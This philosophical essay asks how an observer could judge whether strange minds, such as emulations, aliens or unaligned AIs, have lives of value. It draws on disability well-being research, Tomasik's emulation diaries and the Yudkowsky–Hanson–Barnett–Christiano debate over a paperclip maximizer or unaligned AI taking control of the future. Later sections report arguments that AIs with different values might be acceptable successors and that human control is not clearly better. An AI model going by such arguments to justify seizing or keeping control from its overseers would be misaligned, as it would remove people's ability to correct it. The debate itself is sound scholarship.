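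In *Chronic Illness as a Source of Happiness*, Hoppe (2013) objects to the word "paradox", because the result is puzzling only to someone who assumes that health largely determines how good a life is. Hoppe interviewed a woman with multiple sclerosis who had eight carers and spent most of the day in bed. She had given up sport, but she listened to the radio a lot, had many visitors and said that she led a good life. Hoppe left feeling sorry for her and doubting that she was really so happy, a reaction Hoppe attributes to how people learn to think about disability. Someone who imagines being disabled may also think mainly about what she would lose and overlook what she could still enjoy, such as the radio and visitors.

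Locked-in syndrome is a more extreme case. People with this condition are conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak, and many communicate by blinking or moving their eyes. In *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) asked members of a French patients' association to rate their well-being from −5 (the worst period of their lives) to +5 (the best period before they were locked in). Of the 65 patients in the final sample, 47 (72%) gave a rating of 0 or higher, which the study classed as happy, and 18 (28%) gave a negative rating. The median was +3 in the happy group and −4 in the unhappy group.

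Those figures leave out most of the patients Bruno and colleagues invited. They wrote to 168 patients, of whom 91 (54%) replied, and excluded 26 of these because of missing answers. The share of invited patients who were happy could be anywhere from 28%, if all 103 missing patients were unhappy, to 89%, if all of them were happy. The 26 excluded patients had more pain and less education than the others, and the 77 who never replied may have been even worse off.

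The answers may also be biased. The patients needed helpers to fill in the questionnaire, and some may not have wanted to sound miserable in front of them. Those who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier, perhaps because they had adapted or because unhappy patients died sooner. Bruno and colleagues think that most of the biases would make the patients seem happier than they were. Nostalgia for life before the illness might have had the opposite effect by making the present look worse.

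Some of the other answers are hard to reconcile with the high ratings. Only about half of the happy patients wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped, and only 21% of the whole sample spent most of the day on activities they considered important. But only 4 of the 59 who answered a question about euthanasia expressed a wish for it, though euthanasia was illegal in France.

Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, followed patients for six years. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, nearly 75% of the 39 patients reported a stable or improved quality of life, and the severity of their physical handicap at the start was not correlated with their quality of life at the end. This makes it less likely that patients gave high ratings only because they were surveyed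 on a good day, but the second survey could not include patients who had died.

*Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, a research review by Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), reports that patients with the syndrome rate their lives more positively than their carers and relatives assume. In *A european survey on attitudes towards pain and end-of-life issues*, Demertzi, Jox and colleagues (2014) found that 59% of respondents thought being locked in was worse for patients than being in a vegetative or minimally conscious state. So most respondents seem to have thought it better to have little or no awareness than to live with a condition in which many patients say they are happy.

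The gap was even larger in a 1994 study of people with paralysis of all four limbs. Gill (1999) reports in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* that 86% of them rated their quality of life as average or better, while only 17% of emergency staff thought they would give their own lives that rating if they were paralysed in this way. Gill's list comes from a campaign group, Not Dead Yet, so it may favour studies with this kind of result.

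Outsiders are right that disability can make life worse. Hoppe cites studies that found lower life satisfaction among disabled people, especially those with several disabilities. According to *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, becoming disabled can reduce a person's well-being, and for some people the decline is long-term. Outsiders seem to be mistaken about how much worse life gets, and for how many people.

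Outsiders can also overlook suffering. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 patients reported pain, and most of them said they had not told clinical staff about it.

High ratings may also mean less than they seem to. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with a progressive paralysing disease, disputes Albrecht and Devlieger's view that people weigh the good things in their lives against the bad. It found that people instead answered by naming the good things they still experienced. If that is how people answer, a high rating is strong evidence that a life has good things in it, but weaker evidence that it is going well overall.

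### Contentment that comes from expecting little

A person may also say she is content because she has stopped hoping for anything better. Someone who has been poor or oppressed all her life may learn to want only what she can get. Philosophers call such preferences adaptive. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum think cases like this show why we shouldn't measure people's well-being only by how satisfied they are. On their "capability approach", people should have certain real opportunities, such as the chance to be healthy or educated, even if they are satisfied without them.

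*Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome*, a review of 39 studies, found that adults with Down syndrome rated their quality of life higher than others rated it for them. The adults may have had too little experience to know what they were missing, or the people rating them may have compared these lives with their own and marked them down for being different. We can't tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right.

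The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009) against discounting disabled people's preferences as adaptive. People adapt to many things, including parenthood and old age, and we don't usually conclude that their contentment is an illusion. A critic who treats disabled people's contentment differently seems to have to assume that disability is bad for them, but their testimony was supposed to be evidence about whether it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* similarly argues that if disability is harmful by definition, nobody can investigate whether it is harmful. Barnes also complains in her *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu* that the two philosophers don't take enough account of the special difficulties of judging disability.

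Sen and Nussbaum can still be right about justice. Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, separates preferences that are a bad guide to a person's own interests from those that are a bad guide to what society owes her. For example, a town may owe a wheelchair user a ramp to the library even if she is right that her life is going well.

Some contented people are mistaken about their own interests, but an observer needs evidence of this that doesn't depend on her dislike of their way of life. She might find that people who complain get punished, or that nearly everyone who gets the chance to live differently takes it and doesn't want to go back.

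### From disabled humans to unlike minds

The people in these studies were the same species as those who judged them, and most could answer questions. If outsiders still make large mistakes about them, an observer should be much less confident about the welfare of minds that don't share her kind of body or history.

Humans often adapt to misfortune, but other minds may not. An alien might never get used to an injury, or it might be wretched in conditions that look luxurious to us. So the human evidence is a reason to be less certain whether an unlike mind's life is good or bad, but it doesn't show that such minds are happier than they look.

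Researchers can discover these mistakes only by checking them against the patients' own ratings, and nobody knows how to get ratings from the builders.

Imagination can mislead us about the reasoners who feel nothing good or bad. They aren't bored, lonely or disappointed, but a person who pictures a life without pleasure is likely to picture something bleak, like depression, which feels bad. Like the person who imagines hanging upside down in an attic, she has imagined what it would be like for *her* to live as they do.

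### Tomasik's emulation

Tomasik's essay on Reducing Suffering includes two fictional diary entries by an emulation that cares only for work. In the first, dated 2120, the emulation has spent an hour fixing 48 of the 63 software bugs on its list and exchanging information with the brains of 23 subordinates. It is "just a little bit proud" of one subordinate, which descends from it through several generations of copying. It then takes 40 seconds off to write in its diary.

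The emulation remembers being human. As a child it built huge towers out of blocks, and in high school it played in a simulated orchestra. It enjoyed these things then, but now thinks they were a waste of time. It says it is not particularly happy but has a sense of purpose that many humans lacked. Humans once thought an insect's enjoyment of its food was worthless compared with their own art, and the emulation thinks human art is worthless compared with technological progress. It wishes humans could feel what it feels, because then they would understand.

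The diary's narrator has at least pride and a sense of purpose, so it is not quite like the joyless workers in Bostrom's scenario. Whether these make its life go well depends partly on which theory of welfare is right. If only pleasure counts, its life contains rather little that is good, but if achieving one's aims also counts, it may be doing very well. A human who finds the diary depressing hasn't shown that the narrator's life is bad for the narrator.

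By Paul's standard, the emulation is in a better position to judge than its human critics, since it has experienced both play and total devotion to work. But it is also rather like the vampire, because engineers altered its brain and it now approves of the result. If Bostrom is right that play was useful to our ancestors, though, evolution gave us our love of play whether or not it was good for us. So we can't dismiss the emulation's preferences just because something outside its control shaped them.

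A better reason for doubt is how companies selected the emulations. They made many altered copies and kept the most productive. A copy that hated the work, and so did less of it, would not have been copied again. As with the locked-in patients, an observer may be hearing mainly from those for whom things went well.

The second diary entry, from 2121, confirms this suspicion. The emulation has joined a team that rewires brains to find improvements, mostly by trial and error. Most changes cause defects, which are usually fairly harmless, but tampering with the circuits for reward and punishment sometimes produces brains in severe pain. One of these sent out "horrific screaming signals". The team studied it for a few subjective minutes while the signals continued, then terminated it. The narrator supposes that this would once have bothered it, but it now thinks that pleasure and pain hardly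 matter compared with technological progress. It also realises that many of its sibling copies must have ended the same way.

Tomasik draws different lessons from the two entries. He means the first to make readers more sympathetic to strange minds. He thinks people too readily treat humans as the good guys and aliens or machines as the bad guys, and that we might value these minds more if we got to know them. He cites the ancient Greek thinker Xenophanes, who joked that horses and oxen would draw their gods as horses and oxen, and thinks we may be making the same mistake when we imagine a beautiful future.

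The second entry illustrates that his tolerance stops at excessive suffering. He would accept very strange ideas of beauty, but not the equivalent of human sacrifice.

The emulation could ask why humans should give up their attachment to play but keep their objection to pain. Tomasik doesn't discuss this, but a reasonable answer is that none of the emulations seems to mind the loss of play, while the screaming copy presumably minded its pain a great deal. Someone who condemns the experiment is therefore siding with one member of the society against another, not simply imposing a human taste on all of them. James's rule that the party who feels more has the truer view also favours the copy over the diarist.

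Tomasik also warns against the opposite mistake of reading human traits into something that doesn't have them. His narrator is easy to sympathise with because it is still basically human, but extraterrestrials or a runaway AI might not be. An observer who knew only the first diary entry might imagine a loyal, hard-working colleague and not suspect what that colleague would be willing to watch.

### Condemning and dismissing

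The two diary entries suggest that condemning a society may take less understanding than dismissing it. An observer who dismisses its members' lives as barren is claiming that none of them contains anything good, but she may need to find only one terrible thing to condemn what happens there. She could know almost nothing about the emulations' work, friendships or ambitions and still have good reason to say that nobody should treat a copy as they treated the one that screamed.

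Claiming that lives in a society are barren, like claiming that they are empty, requires ruling out every counterexample, whereas one well-supported case of agony is enough to show that something terrible is happening there. This difference doesn't depend on bad things always being easier to recognise than good ones, since one well-supported case of joy would show that the society wasn't barren.

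Extreme suffering may also be easier to evaluate than most experiences. Dougherty and colleagues point out that people who have been tortured agree about the value of that experience, while people who have eaten durian, a strong-smelling fruit, do not agree about the value of eating it. An observer who knows that a being is in agony can evaluate the agony without imagining it or appreciating anything else about the being's life.

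People who dismiss a life often have weaker grounds. They may notice that it lacks something valuable and conclude that it isn't worth much. *Disability, discrimination and death*, an article about treating newborn babies, distinguishes whether life with a disability is worth living from whether it would be better without the disability. The same distinction applies to the emulations. Their lives might be better with music, but this doesn't show that their lives contain nothing good now.

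Condemning a whole society is harder than condemning one of its practices. Suppose a million emulations live contentedly and a hundred copies die in agony in experiments each year. An observer can object to the experiments after learning about just one. To say that the society is bad overall, or that it would be better if it had never existed, she needs to know how the million are doing, and she may need to decide whether their contentment outweighs the agony. That could take as much understanding as judging that the emulations don't matter.

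She also has to know that the signal indicates agony. She has good evidence that the copy's screaming does, because its brain descends from a human one and the engineers had just tampered with the circuits that produce pain. But the rewiring might have broken the link between screaming and pain, so she would want to check what was happening inside the brain.

The evidence about the builders is much weaker. Suppose that whenever a piece breaks off one of their structures, the surrounding parts send out rapid pulses until something replaces it. The pulses might be a cry of pain, or they might be like a smoke alarm, which sounds until somebody deals with the problem. Suppose the observer starts with a 10% estimate of the chance that a breakage causes agony. If she knows the pulses are five times as likely with agony as without it, her estimate should rise to about 36%. But if she has no idea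 how a builder in agony would behave, she has no reason to think the pulses are more likely in either case, and her estimate should stay at 10%.

So condemning a society still takes some interpretation, though it doesn't require translating everything its members say. An observer also doesn't have to be certain before she acts. If humans were breaking pieces off the structures for research, even a 10% chance of causing agony would be a strong reason to stop, at least until somebody found out what the pulses were.

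## Judging a society by its aims

The fact that a society's goals mean nothing to us isn't enough to show that its world is worth nothing. Someone could accept that the emulations are conscious and fairly content, and still call their society worthless because all they want is technological progress. People are even more tempted to say this about beings whose goals they can't make sense of. Either judgment needs a further premise. One possible premise, about what has value, is that a world is worth only as much as the goals its inhabitants achieve. A quite different one, about what causes valuable things to exist, is that beings with worthless goals are unlikely to produce anything valuable by accident.

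### Yudkowsky's argument

The best-known argument in this area comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he claims that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by something that has inherited human morals reliably and in detail, along with what he calls "metamorals", roughly the standards people use to revise their morals.

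His example of what could go wrong is a paperclip maximizer, an imagined machine that always takes whichever action leads to the most paperclips. It has nothing against humans, but if it became powerful enough, it would fill the universe with paperclips. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Human values have many parts. For example, people want pleasant experiences, but they also want variety, and they want to make real discoveries and not just feel as if they had.
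2. Some of these parts are essential. Without any one of them, a future would be worth almost nothing, even if it had all the others.
3. Many possible minds lack these values, and being intelligent doesn't give a mind the values it lacks.
4. Valuable things come about because something that values them works to create them.
5. So if a mind that lacks an essential value takes control of the future, the future will probably be worth almost nothing.

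Yudkowsky supports the second step with three imagined minds. The first has nearly all human values but doesn't get bored, so it finds one wonderful experience and replays it forever. The second wants the feelings humans enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels as if it has helped a friend or found the perfect lover when it has done neither. The third makes real discoveries but doesn't value experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them.

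One objection to the third step is that boredom is useful, so any successful mind would have it. Yudkowsky replies that trying new things is useful only up to a point. An efficient agent would explore for a while, settle on the best option it had found, and then repeat it indefinitely. Humans want novelty for its own sake because evolution happened to build them that way. He also argues that a superintelligent machine would not see its goal as silly and replace it, because it would need some other value by which to judge the goal silly.

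None of this depends on other minds being impossible to understand. Yudkowsky says he would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings pursuing goals he couldn't comprehend, "people whose life-stories I could never understand". He thinks a good future would look like that, and that a future without human values would merely be dull. *In Praise of Boredom* adds that we might want to be friends with an alien species that had independently evolved sympathy, boredom and consciousness. So he thinks a world could be worth something without descending from ours, but that the right values are unlikely to turn up by chance.

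### How much one missing part matters

Whether losing one value makes a future worthless depends on how the parts of value combine. Suppose a future has four good features, each scored from 0 to 1, and all four score 1. Losing one feature then removes a quarter of the future's value if that value is the average of the scores, and all of it if the value is their product. Many small defects also greatly reduce a product. Ten features that each score 0.9 give a value of about 0.35, and ten that each score 0.5 give about 0.001.

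Yudkowsky needs something like a product, at least for the essential features. This is plausible for consciousness, since nobody can enjoy a discovery without having experiences. He admits, though, that he doesn't know whether his discoverer without experiences is possible. A product is less plausible for boredom. The mind that replays its favourite experience enjoys it every time, and if the repetition never bothers it, it is hard to see why the billionth replay would be worth nothing to that mind. One reader rejected this example in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay. Even if repetition adds little to the value of the world, the world would contain a being who was having a good time, so it wouldn't be morally empty.

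Another reader asked how a paperclip maximizer could be dull if it had mastered space travel and learned how to dismantle planets. That is a fair question about whether its achievements would be interesting, but an observer could find the engineering fascinating and still find nobody there who mattered.

Another objection is that the details of human values may not be worth preserving. One commenter compared them to the formula that the chess computer Deep Blue used to evaluate positions, which he said had 8,000 parts. He argued that someone who lost the formula could build an equally good one by knowing the aim was to win at chess, and that human values are likewise only details serving some simpler goal. Another commenter replied that if Deep Blue had loved the 8,000 parts for their own sake, losing them would have been a disaster for it, whatever its programmers wanted. The same seems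 true of humans. Evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, but few people would be satisfied with descendants who reproduced very efficiently and felt nothing.

One commenter thought it highly probable that an evolved alien species would have something like pleasure and pain, moderately probable that it would have something like human boredom, and improbable that it would have a sense of humour. The same commenter gave a paperclip maximizer a moderate chance of having pleasure and pain, and a low chance of having boredom or humour. These are guesses, but if they are about right, even a paperclip maximizer has a reasonable chance of being sentient. A universe full of paperclips might then contain at least one being who mattered, and perhaps many if the machine had copied itself.

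One reader thought Yudkowsky's thesis conflicted with his short story *Three Worlds Collide*, in which humans meet aliens who eat their own children. The aliens didn't inherit any human morals, yet the humans care about the children and want to save them. Another commenter answered that the aliens represent disagreements among humans, so they shouldn't be read as a prediction. Even if it isn't a prediction, the story shows that people can find a society's values horrifying and still think its members matter.

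### Descendants who change

The economist Robin Hanson has long disagreed with Yudkowsky about this. In a comment on the 2009 essay, he asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce humanlike values. Yudkowsky answered that evolution's path seems fortunate to us because we judge it by the values it gave us.

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) replied to a later version of the argument, from a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that knowing how a mind was trained doesn't let anyone predict what it will want once it becomes far more powerful, just as it would have been hard to predict from natural selection that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception. In a passage Hanson quotes, they say that a machine could feel joy if people carefully built it to, but they don't expect this to happen otherwise. Hanson takes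 them to assume that joyful or otherwise valuable states of mind are rare.

Hanson objects that this argument applies equally to our biological descendants, who will also change through culture and selection in ways we can't predict. If unpredictable change makes joy and value unlikely, we should expect our distant descendants to be joyless too. Some people answer that AIs will change faster or that human desires are harder to reshape. Hanson thinks human culture also changes desires quickly and thoroughly, and he sees no reason why it should matter how many years this takes. He also suspects that joy is common.

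Desires may also be more predictable than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. Falk Lieder, commenting on a repost of Hanson's essay, thinks the taste for ice cream was predictable, because a creature with limited brainpower has to recognise useful things by a few rough signs and so will also like new things that show the same signs. Erich Grunewald replied that this doesn't explain poetry, chess or monasticism. Both could be right, since we might be able to predict that evolved beings will find some things rewarding, but not which things. An observer who wants to know whether a society is empty may care mainly about whether its members find anything rewarding. But the prediction that they will is about what they will seek, and it takes a further argument to show that they will feel anything when they get it.

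How much a change in values matters depends partly on what kind of value changes. In an exchange in Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Katja tells Hanson that she wouldn't mind coming to enjoy different foods, but would mind no longer valuing having food she likes. Asked for an example of a worrying change, she suggests AIs that just want to make profits. Hanson answers that people already want to make profits. That is true, but most people also want other things, and they want money partly to pay for them. An agent that wanted only profit would be much stranger than a person who wants to make profits.

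Even if Hanson is right that AIs and our descendants are in the same position, this only shows that it is inconsistent to worry about one and not the other. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes Hanson as accusing people of arbitrary partiality for treating AIs as outsiders and future humans as part of the group. He thinks Hanson has noticed something important and uncomfortable. If human values would drift until our descendants seemed as alien to us as a paperclip maximizer, a person could consistently conclude that both futures would be worthless.

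Hanson also has practical reasons for tolerance. In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, he says that people are rightly wary of the global control it would take to stop every team from creating descendants without officially approved values. He calls such control "value totalitarianism", though he admits it deserves consideration. Someone replied that a computer virus could also be called our "descendant". The word makes tolerance sound natural because it suggests a child, but part of the disagreement is whether what we create would be anything like a child.

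The Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes a blog post in which Hanson compares living among much more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees need the locals to obey the law and respect their savings, but not to share their values. This is a sensible reason for humans to care more about robots' conduct than about their ultimate goals. But it doesn't show whether the robots' society has any value of its own, because machines that felt nothing could still respect property rights perfectly.

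### Worthless goals and the beings who pursue them

Matthew Barnett objects to the picture of the paperclip maximizer itself. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he considers "unaligned" AIs, which don't share human preferences, using total utilitarianism, the view that the best future is the one with the greatest total welfare. On this view, it matters whether beings are conscious or have preferences, and how well their lives go, but wanting the same things as humans doesn't matter in itself.

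He imagines a civilisation of conscious paperclip makers who get satisfaction from each new paperclip. He sees no contradiction in this and points out that humans are similar. A person's desire for a luxury wristwatch doesn't seem to him much more worthy than an AI's desire for a paperclip, but we don't conclude that a watch collector's happiness is worth nothing. Getting either object can benefit someone even if the object is unimportant. So the fact that a civilisation's goals are arbitrary doesn't by itself show that it has almost no moral value.

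As with the cathedral and its wretched builders, the value of achieving a goal is separate from the welfare of those who pursue it. Suppose one team of paperclip makers loves the work, another hates it, and a third consists of machines that feel nothing. Each team makes a million paperclips. The paperclips are worth the same, but the first team is doing well, the second is doing badly, and the third may have no one in it who could do either. An observer can't tell which team is which from the value of the paperclips.

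A critic could reply that goals and welfare aren't completely separate. On some theories, achievement makes a life go better only if it is worthwhile, so a lifetime spent making paperclips would add less to someone's welfare than one spent on medical research. This view depends partly on whether aims can be objectively worthless. But even if it is right, the paperclip maker loses only one possible benefit. She could still enjoy her work and have friends, and pain would still be bad for her.

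Barnett thinks people find unaligned AIs worthless largely because they picture paperclip maximizers. Yudkowsky's example combines a goal that looks pointless with a machine that most readers assume feels nothing, and readers may not notice which of the two bothers them. Changing one at a time helps separate them. If the machine enjoyed every paperclip, many people would probably think somewhat better of its universe. If it felt nothing but composed symphonies that nobody would hear, they might still think something was missing.

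Barnett also doubts that the picture is realistic. Developers train AIs largely on human writing, so he expects AIs to pick up many human ideas about what is worth having, even if their preferences end up different from ours. He thinks they may well be conscious too, partly because octopuses and humans seem to have evolved consciousness separately. He concludes that, from a total utilitarian standpoint, it is very uncertain whether making AIs share human preferences would improve the future, and that on balance it might make roughly no difference.

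### Whether value has to be aimed at

In some of the strongest replies to Barnett, critics accept that strange beings can have lives that go well, but deny that happiness will appear in large amounts as a side effect of making something else. One critic, whom others in the discussion call Ryan, expects the vast majority of value to come from people deliberately trying to create it. Computers designed to run good lives could produce far more welfare than computers that ran factories and happened to be conscious. He thinks that even if two civilisations both tried to create good experiences, one could easily be a hundred times less efficient at it by the other's standards.

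Barnett answers that selfish happiness counts as much as any other kind, so an AI that gives itself an intensely pleasant experience does as much good as one that creates another AI to have that experience. Ryan agrees that the motive doesn't matter, but says selfish beings would have little reason to create large numbers of others, so there would be fewer beings to benefit. On a view that adds up welfare, this could make a huge difference.

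Another critic, Rohin, uses a toy model with a million sets of values that someone could have while using human moral concepts. Humans have 1,000 of these, including Rohin's, and an AI aligned with humans gives each equal weight, so his gets a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI has *S* of the million, drawn at random. The chance that his values are among them is *S*/1,000,000, and if they are, they get a weight of 1/*S*. Their expected weight is therefore 1/1,000,000, whatever *S* is. By his standards, the aligned AI is a thousand times better in this respect.

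The model shows why someone who cares about a particular set of values shouldn't want to replace people's current values with a random selection. But it treats every set of values as equally likely and leaves out the possibility that similar values produce similar results. Barnett thinks utilitarian values may be fairly common among intelligent beings, since wanting many good experiences to exist is a simple aim. He also asks whether Rohin should be equally worried about future generations, given that utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. Rohin says he would worry if future generations came to glorify war and slavery, but he expects to have more in common with future humans than with unaligned AIs.

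Rohin also questions the comparison with octopuses. Animals have to think and learn with the same brain, and pain may have evolved to deal with that constraint. AI developers can separate the two processes, so a machine might learn without anything like pain. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that something like this is right, though he calls the number made up. If it is right, the fact that consciousness evolved more than once among animals is weaker evidence that it will appear in machines.

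Another commenter thinks that even someone neutral between humans and AIs should want humans to stay in control for now, because humans could hand over control later if they concluded that this would be better. Barnett replies that this keeps the option open only if humans would use it well, and he thinks the argument assumes that human values are special.

These replies give good reasons to think that a society that doesn't aim at welfare will produce much less of it than it could, but they don't show that it will produce none. Farmers usually keep hens to sell their eggs, and the hens' lives still go well or badly.

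### Which successors would be good ones

The AI researcher Paul Christiano asked in 2018 which unaligned AIs humans should be happy to have as successors. Barnett quotes him disagreeing with people who would be happy for our AI descendants whatever they did. Christiano thinks these people compare AIs to children, but that comparing AIs to corporations would be just as accurate. He can imagine a strange new civilisation making its own kind of art, but he can as easily imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit.

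He separates the claim that we should care about an AI's welfare from the claim that we should be happy with whatever it decides to do. Sympathetic people may confuse the two, but a person can easily accept the first and reject the second. Parents care about a toddler's welfare without letting the toddler run the house, and someone could think that the conscious paperclip makers deserve kindness without wanting to give them the galaxy.

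Christiano calls an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of building an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0 and a future with an aligned AI is worth 100, the gamble is worth 90 on average, so a good successor has to produce a future worth more than 90. This standard is so demanding that a society half as valuable as the future with an aligned AI would fail it. An AI that is not a good successor could therefore still create a society with a lot of moral value.

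He thinks some unaligned AIs would pass, partly because of the golden rule. He wants to help people in poverty and animals on factory farms, even though they can offer him little in return, because he would want their help if the positions were reversed. He has similar intuitions about aliens, and would feel uncomfortable if the people of Earth took advantage of the people of Alpha Centauri. He would find this argument extremely persuasive for an AI that came from the same range of possible civilisations as we did, for example because someone had simulated the evolution of intelligent life. He finds the question much more confusing for the AIs that people are likely to build.

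The golden rule is a good reason not to mistreat strangers whose goals seem pointless. But to follow it, an observer has to ask what she would want in the other being's position, which assumes that somebody occupies that position. She also needs some idea of what that being wants. She can ask the emulations, but with the builders she can do little more than guess that, if anyone is there, they would like her to leave their structures alone.

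Christiano doesn't expect much value to appear by luck. If an AI wanted to create certain objects, and these turned out to be conscious and have good experiences, he thinks the value would probably still be too small to matter much, because nobody would be trying to increase it. This argument is close to Yudkowsky's fourth step and to Ryan's reply to Barnett. Christiano guesses that the flourishing of unaligned AIs on their own terms might recover about 25% of the expected value that people would lose by building them, but he says further thought could move this figure to 0% or above 90%.

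Being kind to beings with strange values can also have practical advantages. If two groups each believe that a world run by the other would be worthless, each has a strong reason to fight for complete control. Carlsmith suggests that commitments to be nice and to share power could reduce this conflict, as long as both sides found them credible. Humans and paperclip makers could then live alongside each other without admiring each other's goals, and each could keep part of the available resources for what it cared about.

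### A hundredth of what was possible

Suppose a society spends 99% of its resources on paperclips that nobody enjoys and 1% on lives that go well. If all its resources could have supported a trillion such lives, 1% supports 10 billion, which is more than the number of humans alive today. If each life adds the same value, the society achieves a hundredth of the value it could have.

Someone choosing between this future and the best possible one could reasonably say that this one lacked almost all the value. She would reach nearly the same conclusion if the society contained nobody, since a loss of 99% is nearly as large as a loss of 100%. But destroying the society would kill 10 billion people with good lives, so it would be absurd for someone deciding whether to destroy it to treat it as empty.

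The exact share isn't important. If the society were also a hundred times less efficient at producing good lives, it would still contain 100 million of them. One of Barnett's critics guesses that, by the critic's own standards, a future under unaligned AIs would contain between a hundredth and a twentieth of the best possible value, and a future controlled by other humans between a twentieth and a fifth. Both futures would lack most of the possible value, but nobody would infer that the human one was morally empty.

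If we judged the society by its average welfare instead, it would do as well as one that used all its resources for good lives, because the paperclips have no welfare to bring down the average. If another 2% of its resources supported lives that were as bad as the good ones were good, its total welfare would be negative. The society would then be bad overall, though the many people in it would still matter.

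Yudkowsky's argument best supports the conclusion that if a powerful agent's goals leave out something important, and nobody can stop it, most of the value the future could have had will probably be lost. That is a good reason to be careful about creating such an agent. One commenter under the 2009 essay pointed out that the danger depends heavily on a single agent gaining overwhelming control, and thought competition between many agents might lead to a more complex result.

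An observer who meets an existing society is in a different position from someone deciding what to build. She could use the argument to guess at first that the builders produce little of value, since many possible goals have little to do with welfare. But the builders may have evolved, in which case their goals aren't a random selection. She should revise her guess as she learns more about them. To show that they lack one of Yudkowsky's essential values, she would have to interpret and appreciate what they want, just as she would to rule out goods such as friendship.

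She could reach a conclusion more easily if she found that they only ever wanted more structures. She might then have good grounds for calling their goal pointless by human standards, but she would know little about their welfare, just as she would know little about a stranger's if she had heard only that he collects wristwatches.

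## What objective morality changes

If an observer calls the builders' goal pointless by human standards, someone could reply that human standards may be the wrong ones. This reply makes sense if moral realism is true, because then both humans and the builders could be mistaken about what has worth. If anti-realism is true, it is less clear what such a mistake would be.

### Darwin's bees

Darwin, in *The Descent of Man*, thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as developed as ours. Social instincts are always present, while an impulse such as hunger is strong for a time and then passes. An intelligent animal that had given in to a passing impulse would look back, find its social instinct unsatisfied, and feel that it ought to have acted differently.

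Darwin didn't expect all these animals to have the same conscience. If people lived under exactly the conditions of hive bees, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would interfere. A woman who spared her brother would presumably feel guilty about it.

Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee "would aspire to a milder solution" to overpopulation, so he seems to have expected intelligence to improve the bees' morals. Darwin doubted it, because many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing baby girls. Another critic, Frances Power Cobbe, feared that virtue would not survive if people accepted Darwin's theory. Darwin answered that he hoped few people's belief in virtue was so weak.

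The philosopher Michael Ruse wrote a 1985 essay on extraterrestrials and morality titled *Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?* His general view, stated in *Evolutionary Theory and Christian Ethics*, is that Darwinism points to "an essential relativism about morality". In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, Ruse and Wilson complain that philosophers treat moral premises like mathematical ones, as eternal truths that owe nothing to human evolution. Richards (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*, says that Ruse and Wilson presume an alien race could have a radically different moral system. Richards agrees with them that human morality comes from an evolved capacity, but argues that a radically different morality is impossible.

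Even if such aliens could exist, one side might still be mistaken. Greenberg (2011), answering a reader's question about alien ethics, says the answer depends on whether morality applies to all rational beings, as Kant seems to have thought, or is one species' or culture's way of managing relations among its members. He infers that on Kant's view all rational species would have to make the same moral judgements. That seems too strong, because a standard can apply to beings who haven't yet recognised it, just as a sum has a right answer even when a schoolchild gets it wrong.

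Suppose a species of clever bees believes that a life matters only for what it contributes to the hive. They visit a city and find millions of people busy with their own families, careers and hobbies. The bees admire the engineering but conclude that these people's lives do not matter.

### What would make the verdict true

According to a moral realist, "this society is morally empty" is true if the society contains nothing that matters for its own sake, whatever humans, bees or anyone else thinks. This standard applies to every mind, including minds that reject it, so the bees can be wrong about the city just as humans can be wrong about the builders. Either could be mistaken about what the society contains or about which things matter.

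Constructivists think that moral truths depend on what people would value after suitable reflection. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) gives an example in which a person has a reason to do something if she would judge that she does in "reflective equilibrium", the state she would reach by making her values consistent with each other and with the facts. She may be far from that state now, so she can be wrong about her own reasons. In a simpler form of relativism, a verdict is true or false relative to a society's standards. On either view, humans and the bees may both be right by their own standards. But some constructivists expect all rational beings to reach the same values, so they would say that humans and the bees can't both be right.

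Expressivists think that moral claims express attitudes instead of describing facts. Someone who calls a society empty might be expressing a settled refusal to care about anything in it for its own sake. Expressivists deny that this refusal makes the society empty, and Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, finds their argument convincing. The sentence "a society is empty if and only if I don't care about it" is itself a moral claim, and an expressivist can reject it. She can say that the emulations would matter even if she had never cared about them. This expresses a concern she has now, which extends to situations in which she would not care. She can also admit that her present attitude may rest on false beliefs or careless thinking.

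| View | What makes "this society is morally empty" true | How humans could be wrong | Whether the other society's disagreement is evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Nothing in the society matters, whatever anyone thinks | They have the facts or the standard wrong | Yes, if its members are reliable about moral questions |
| Constructivism or relativism | Nothing in it matters by the standards that apply to the speaker | They have the facts wrong, or misunderstand what their own standards imply | Only if its members know relevant facts, or start from similar values |
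| Expressivism | Nothing beyond what the claim itself says, since calling it true repeats the attitude | They have the facts wrong, or hold an attitude they would give up after thinking in ways they approve of | Only if humans respect how its members form their attitudes |

A person could accept any of these views and agree with Yudkowsky that a future without human values would be worth very little.

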